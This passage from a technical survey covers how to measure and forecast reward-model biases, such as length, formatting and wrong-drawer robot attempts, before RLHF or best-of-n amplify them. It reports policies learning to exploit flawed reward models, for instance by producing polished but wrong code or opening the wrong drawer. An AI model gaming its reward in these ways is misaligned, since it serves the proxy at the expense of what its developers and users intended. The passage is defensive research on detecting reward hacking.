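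This double rewriting works if the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the feature. It would fail if, for example, the rewriter added detail when making a response more confident but not when making one less confident. When Reber and colleagues applied the method to public reward models, the estimated effects of length were much smaller than the raw differences in average score between longer and shorter responses.

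Even the sign of a reward model's length bias can change between datasets. In data from Fein and colleagues, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores rose with length across RewardBench 2 responses, with a rank correlation of 0.27. In their matched mathematics solutions, the same model scored correct answers lower when they were verbose. The difference in subject matter may explain part of the reversal.

Even a perfect rewrite doesn't isolate δ, because some features improve the response and justify part of their bonus. For example, instructions may be harder to follow as a paragraph than as numbered steps. To find out how much of the score change reflects a real difference in quality, the developer needs people to compare the matched versions. Distinguishing a 55% preference from an even split takes about 800 judgements, and the comparison only helps if the judges don't share the reward model's bias.

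### Turning the gap into a forecast

To predict how common a feature will become, the developer can sample responses from the starting policy, measure how often the feature appears, and estimate the average score gap between responses to the same prompt with and without it. The developer then multiplies the feature's starting odds by e^(gap/β) to forecast its new odds. For the running example at β = 0.1, the forecast frequency is 45%, as before.

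The plain gap is the right one to use here, even though it mixes the offset with true quality, because training responds to both. The rewrite estimate is for measuring how much of the growth the feature itself causes.

Detecting an offset takes much less data than forecasting its effect. With 400 responses of each kind, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.06 to 0.34, which excludes zero, but the resulting forecast ranges from 17% to 77%. Estimating the multiplier to within a factor of 1.5 takes about 4,700 responses of each kind.

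Using one average gap also assumes that the gap is similar across prompts and that scores are equally spread with and without the feature. Suppose the gap is 0.4 on half of the prompts and zero on the others. At β = 0.05, the average gap of 0.2 gives a forecast of 86%, but the optimal policy shows the feature in only 55% of its responses, because the rate can't exceed 100% on the affected half. Forecasting each type of prompt separately avoids this error. If the spreads differ, the developer has to compare averages of e^(score/β) instead of average scores.

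Dividing by β assumes that training reaches the optimal policy and uses scores on the same scale as the measurement. The forecast also assumes that the reward model keeps giving the same bonus to the new responses the policy learns to write.

### Tests of the forecast in training

The agreement test by Shapira and colleagues supports the forecast's direction under best-of-n, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) supports it under training. The report models the change in a misbehaviour's log-odds under GRPO as depending on its score advantage, measured in units of the spread within each group. Measurements taken before reinforcement learning predicted whether different reward functions would make a misbehaviour more or less common.

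Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested size as well as direction. They retrained copies of a reward model to give higher or lower scores for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They also retrained a placebo copy in the same way without changing how it scored these features. From each of six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, they ran 200 steps of RLOO against each of the eight altered reward models and the placebo, for a total of 54 runs. Before these runs, they sampled responses from every starting policy and calculated the covariance between each feature and the change in score. For a yes/no feature, this covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in average score change between responses with and without the feature, where p is the share of responses that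 have it.

Wang and colleagues excluded two of the altered reward models, under a rule set in advance, because they made responses grow out of control. For the other six, the forecast gave a consistent direction for 20 changes in the four features, and all 20 directions were correct. It explained 82% of the changes in headers, lists and length, while a forecast based on how much the score fell after deleting a feature explained only 50%. The two forecasts did similarly well on headers and lists, but the deletion forecast explained just 7% of the changes in length. A reward model that gives more reward for headers may also give higher scores to the longer responses that contain them, and deleting the headers doesn't measure that effect.

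The 82% mainly reflects the relative sizes of the changes, because Wang and colleagues fitted the overall scale after the runs. The policies moved only a fifth to a quarter as far as the factor 1/β implies. When Wang and colleagues kept that scale and replaced the original reward model with three better ones, the forecast explained 66% of the changes.

Longer runs came closer to the optimum without reaching it. Cutting β from 0.01 to 0.0025 should have made the eventual rise in formatting four times as large, but it became only 1.9 times as large. The results fit an effective β about 0.0065 higher than the stated one. If the same correction applied to the standing example at β = 0.1, the forecast would fall only from 45% to 42%. But these experiments used β values of 0.02 or less, and in a later test the correction was smaller when the reward for formatting rose and absent when it fell.

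Quality was harder to forecast than the features. Wang and colleagues used the same covariance to predict changes in the gap between the proxy reward and stronger reward models' scores. The forecast's ranking of the six altered reward models had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the actual ranking over steps 20 to 30, which fell to −0.77 by steps 160 to 200. Six reward models is a small sample, but the ranking also reversed in a repeat experiment and under GRPO. It did not reverse for the three real upgrades. The reversal seems to depend on how far the policy has moved from its starting point, so the developer should repeat the measurement on later checkpoints.

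*PoEM* (2026) previews the effect of a new reward by combining policies already trained on other rewards. According to its discussion section, nobody has tested whether the method predicts unintended effects, such as rare failures.

### Good averages that hide a growing error

A reward model can have high overall accuracy even if it barely distinguishes good responses from the bad ones that training will favour. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a robot that must open the middle of several drawers. A reward model called Robometer scored camera images of the robot's attempts. For the starting policy, a random success outscored a random failure 85.0% of the time (the AUC, or AUROC), but outscored a random attempt that opened the wrong drawer only 53.9% of the time.

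The overall AUC is a weighted average over kinds of failure. Wrong-drawer attempts made up about 17% of the failures, so

0.850 ≈ 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914

and the high score comes almost entirely from attempts that achieved little.

Training with PPO against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points, from 14.1% to 25.0%. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, compared with 0.32 across all attempts. Because successes and wrong-drawer attempts both scored well above average, both became more common at the expense of other attempts, even though successes still scored highest.

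Luo and colleagues turned this into a check, done before training, of whether the unwanted outcome scores higher on average than the outcomes it competes with. The check correctly predicted whether training would amplify the outcome in all nine studies, and seven of those predictions were made in advance. In a task where a robot had to stack a red cube, the check flagged one of three layouts. Stacking the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in that layout and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

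The nine studies cover only two tasks, so they are not nine independent confirmations. The check also requires knowing which outcomes compete. For the drawers, Luo and colleagues compared wrong-drawer attempts with all attempts. For the cubes, they compared wrong stacks only with correct ones, because the policy chose between the two cubes by position.

A similar breakdown would help with chatbots. In the running example, the reward model misorders 1.0% of all pairs but 11% of the pairs in which only the worse response has the feature, so a developer who checks only the overall figure will miss the higher error rate.

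### Auditing the highest scores

Average scores can miss errors among the very best-scoring responses, which matter most for best-of-n. Gui and colleagues audit these directly. With 32 responses per prompt, their statistic is

share correct among the four highest-scoring − share correct among all 32

A negative value means that the top-scoring responses are worse than average. Six of the 65 pairings of task and reward model had negative values. These are the code-generation failures, all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems.

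To test whether the statistic is useful, they split the prompts for each pairing in half. If the value was negative on one half, they used that half to choose a limit on n and tested the limit on the other half. They then asked how well different measurements identified the cases where a limit brought a clear gain:

| Measurement | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Quality among the top scores | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
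| Ranking accuracy | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
| Spread of the highest scores | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

The audit did not clearly beat ranking accuracy. The 95% interval for the difference between them runs from −0.003 to 0.042, and only nine of the 130 half-datasets had a clear gain. Ranking accuracy did well because the six failing reward models were poor overall on these programming problems, with accuracies between 38.7% and 53.7%.

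The audit also identifies which values of n are at risk. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With Starling-7B, any selection was harmful, and best-of-32 was 16.5 points worse than a random response. Across the six failing pairings, the limit raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points, though a selection rule that favours high scores without always taking the top one did about as well.

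The high-scoring wrong programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to define the requested function and describe it in a comment. The failures also depended on which policy generated the responses. Eurus-RM-7B's top choices were better than average among responses from Llama 3 but worse than average among those from Claude 3 Haiku.

This audit would miss the offset in the standing example, because the top eighth of responses by score have an average true reward of about 1.6 with or without the bonus. Counting how many of those responses have the feature, instead of how many are correct, would find it, since 13.2% have the feature, compared with 10% of all responses.

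### Style-controlled benchmarks and reward distances

*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether style can outweigh correctness. It uses correct and incorrect responses written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to a version with one wrong word, and 4.66 to a longer version with the same mistake.

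The reward model with the highest overall accuracy on RM-Bench, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, preferred the correct response in 89.0% of comparisons when it had the more elaborate style, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6% when the incorrect response was more elaborate. If score differences are normally distributed with equal spread in all three cases, the elaborate style was worth about as much as being correct. That bonus is far larger than the one in the standing example, which would hardly change the results of such a benchmark. RM-Bench also covers only length and formatting, and its responses come from GPT-4o instead of the policy a developer wants to train.

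Unlike most benchmarks, RM-Bench has been compared with distortion in trained policies. Among four reward models used for PPO, those with higher accuracy on the hardest chat comparisons produced policies that relied less on style. RM-Bench accuracy had a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) with the policies' performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks. This p-value is too low, because it appears to count each reward model three times, once for each kind of task.

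*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduces EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions. EPIC removes differences that cannot affect the best policy, then computes the correlation between what remains. The distance is √((1 − correlation)/2), which ranges from 0 to 1. In the running example, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.998, so the distance is 0.03. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 would give the same distance, so EPIC can't distinguish a consistent bonus from harmless noise.

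*STARC* (2023) proves that EPIC also fails to bound how far a policy's reward might fall below what it could have earned. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that STARC's distances give both upper and lower bounds on differences in performance. All these distances require the true reward, which chatbot developers don't have. EPIC predicted the results of training in small simulated control tasks, but nobody appears to have tested either distance against trained language models.

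### The metrics compared

| Metric | What it measures | Bears on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | Share of pairs in the right order | Mainly best-of-n | Correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results for 113 reward models, but little help in choosing among decent ones for PPO |
| Gap in average score within prompts | Offset plus any difference in true quality | Both | Direction right under best-of-n for Shapira and colleagues, in 20 of 20 changes for Wang and colleagues and in nine of nine robot studies for Luo and colleagues |
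| Score change after a rewrite | Effect of the feature itself | Both | Explained 50% of changes in training, against 82% for the covariance; not tested as a forecast for best-of-n |
| Quality among the top scores | Whether the highest-scoring responses are worse than average | Best-of-n | AUC of 0.983, not clearly better than accuracy's 0.972, for Gui and colleagues |
| Style-controlled accuracy | Whether length and formatting outweigh correctness | Both; tested only for training | Four reward models, for Liu and colleagues |
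| Harm-aware accuracy | Ranking errors that training could amplify | Training | Correlations below 0.4 for 13 reward models |
| Reward variance | How strongly scores separate the policy's responses | Training, mainly its speed | Correlation of 0.83 for six reward functions |
| EPIC and STARC distances | Overall difference from a known true reward | Training, in theory | EPIC predicted results in small control tasks; no known test with language models |
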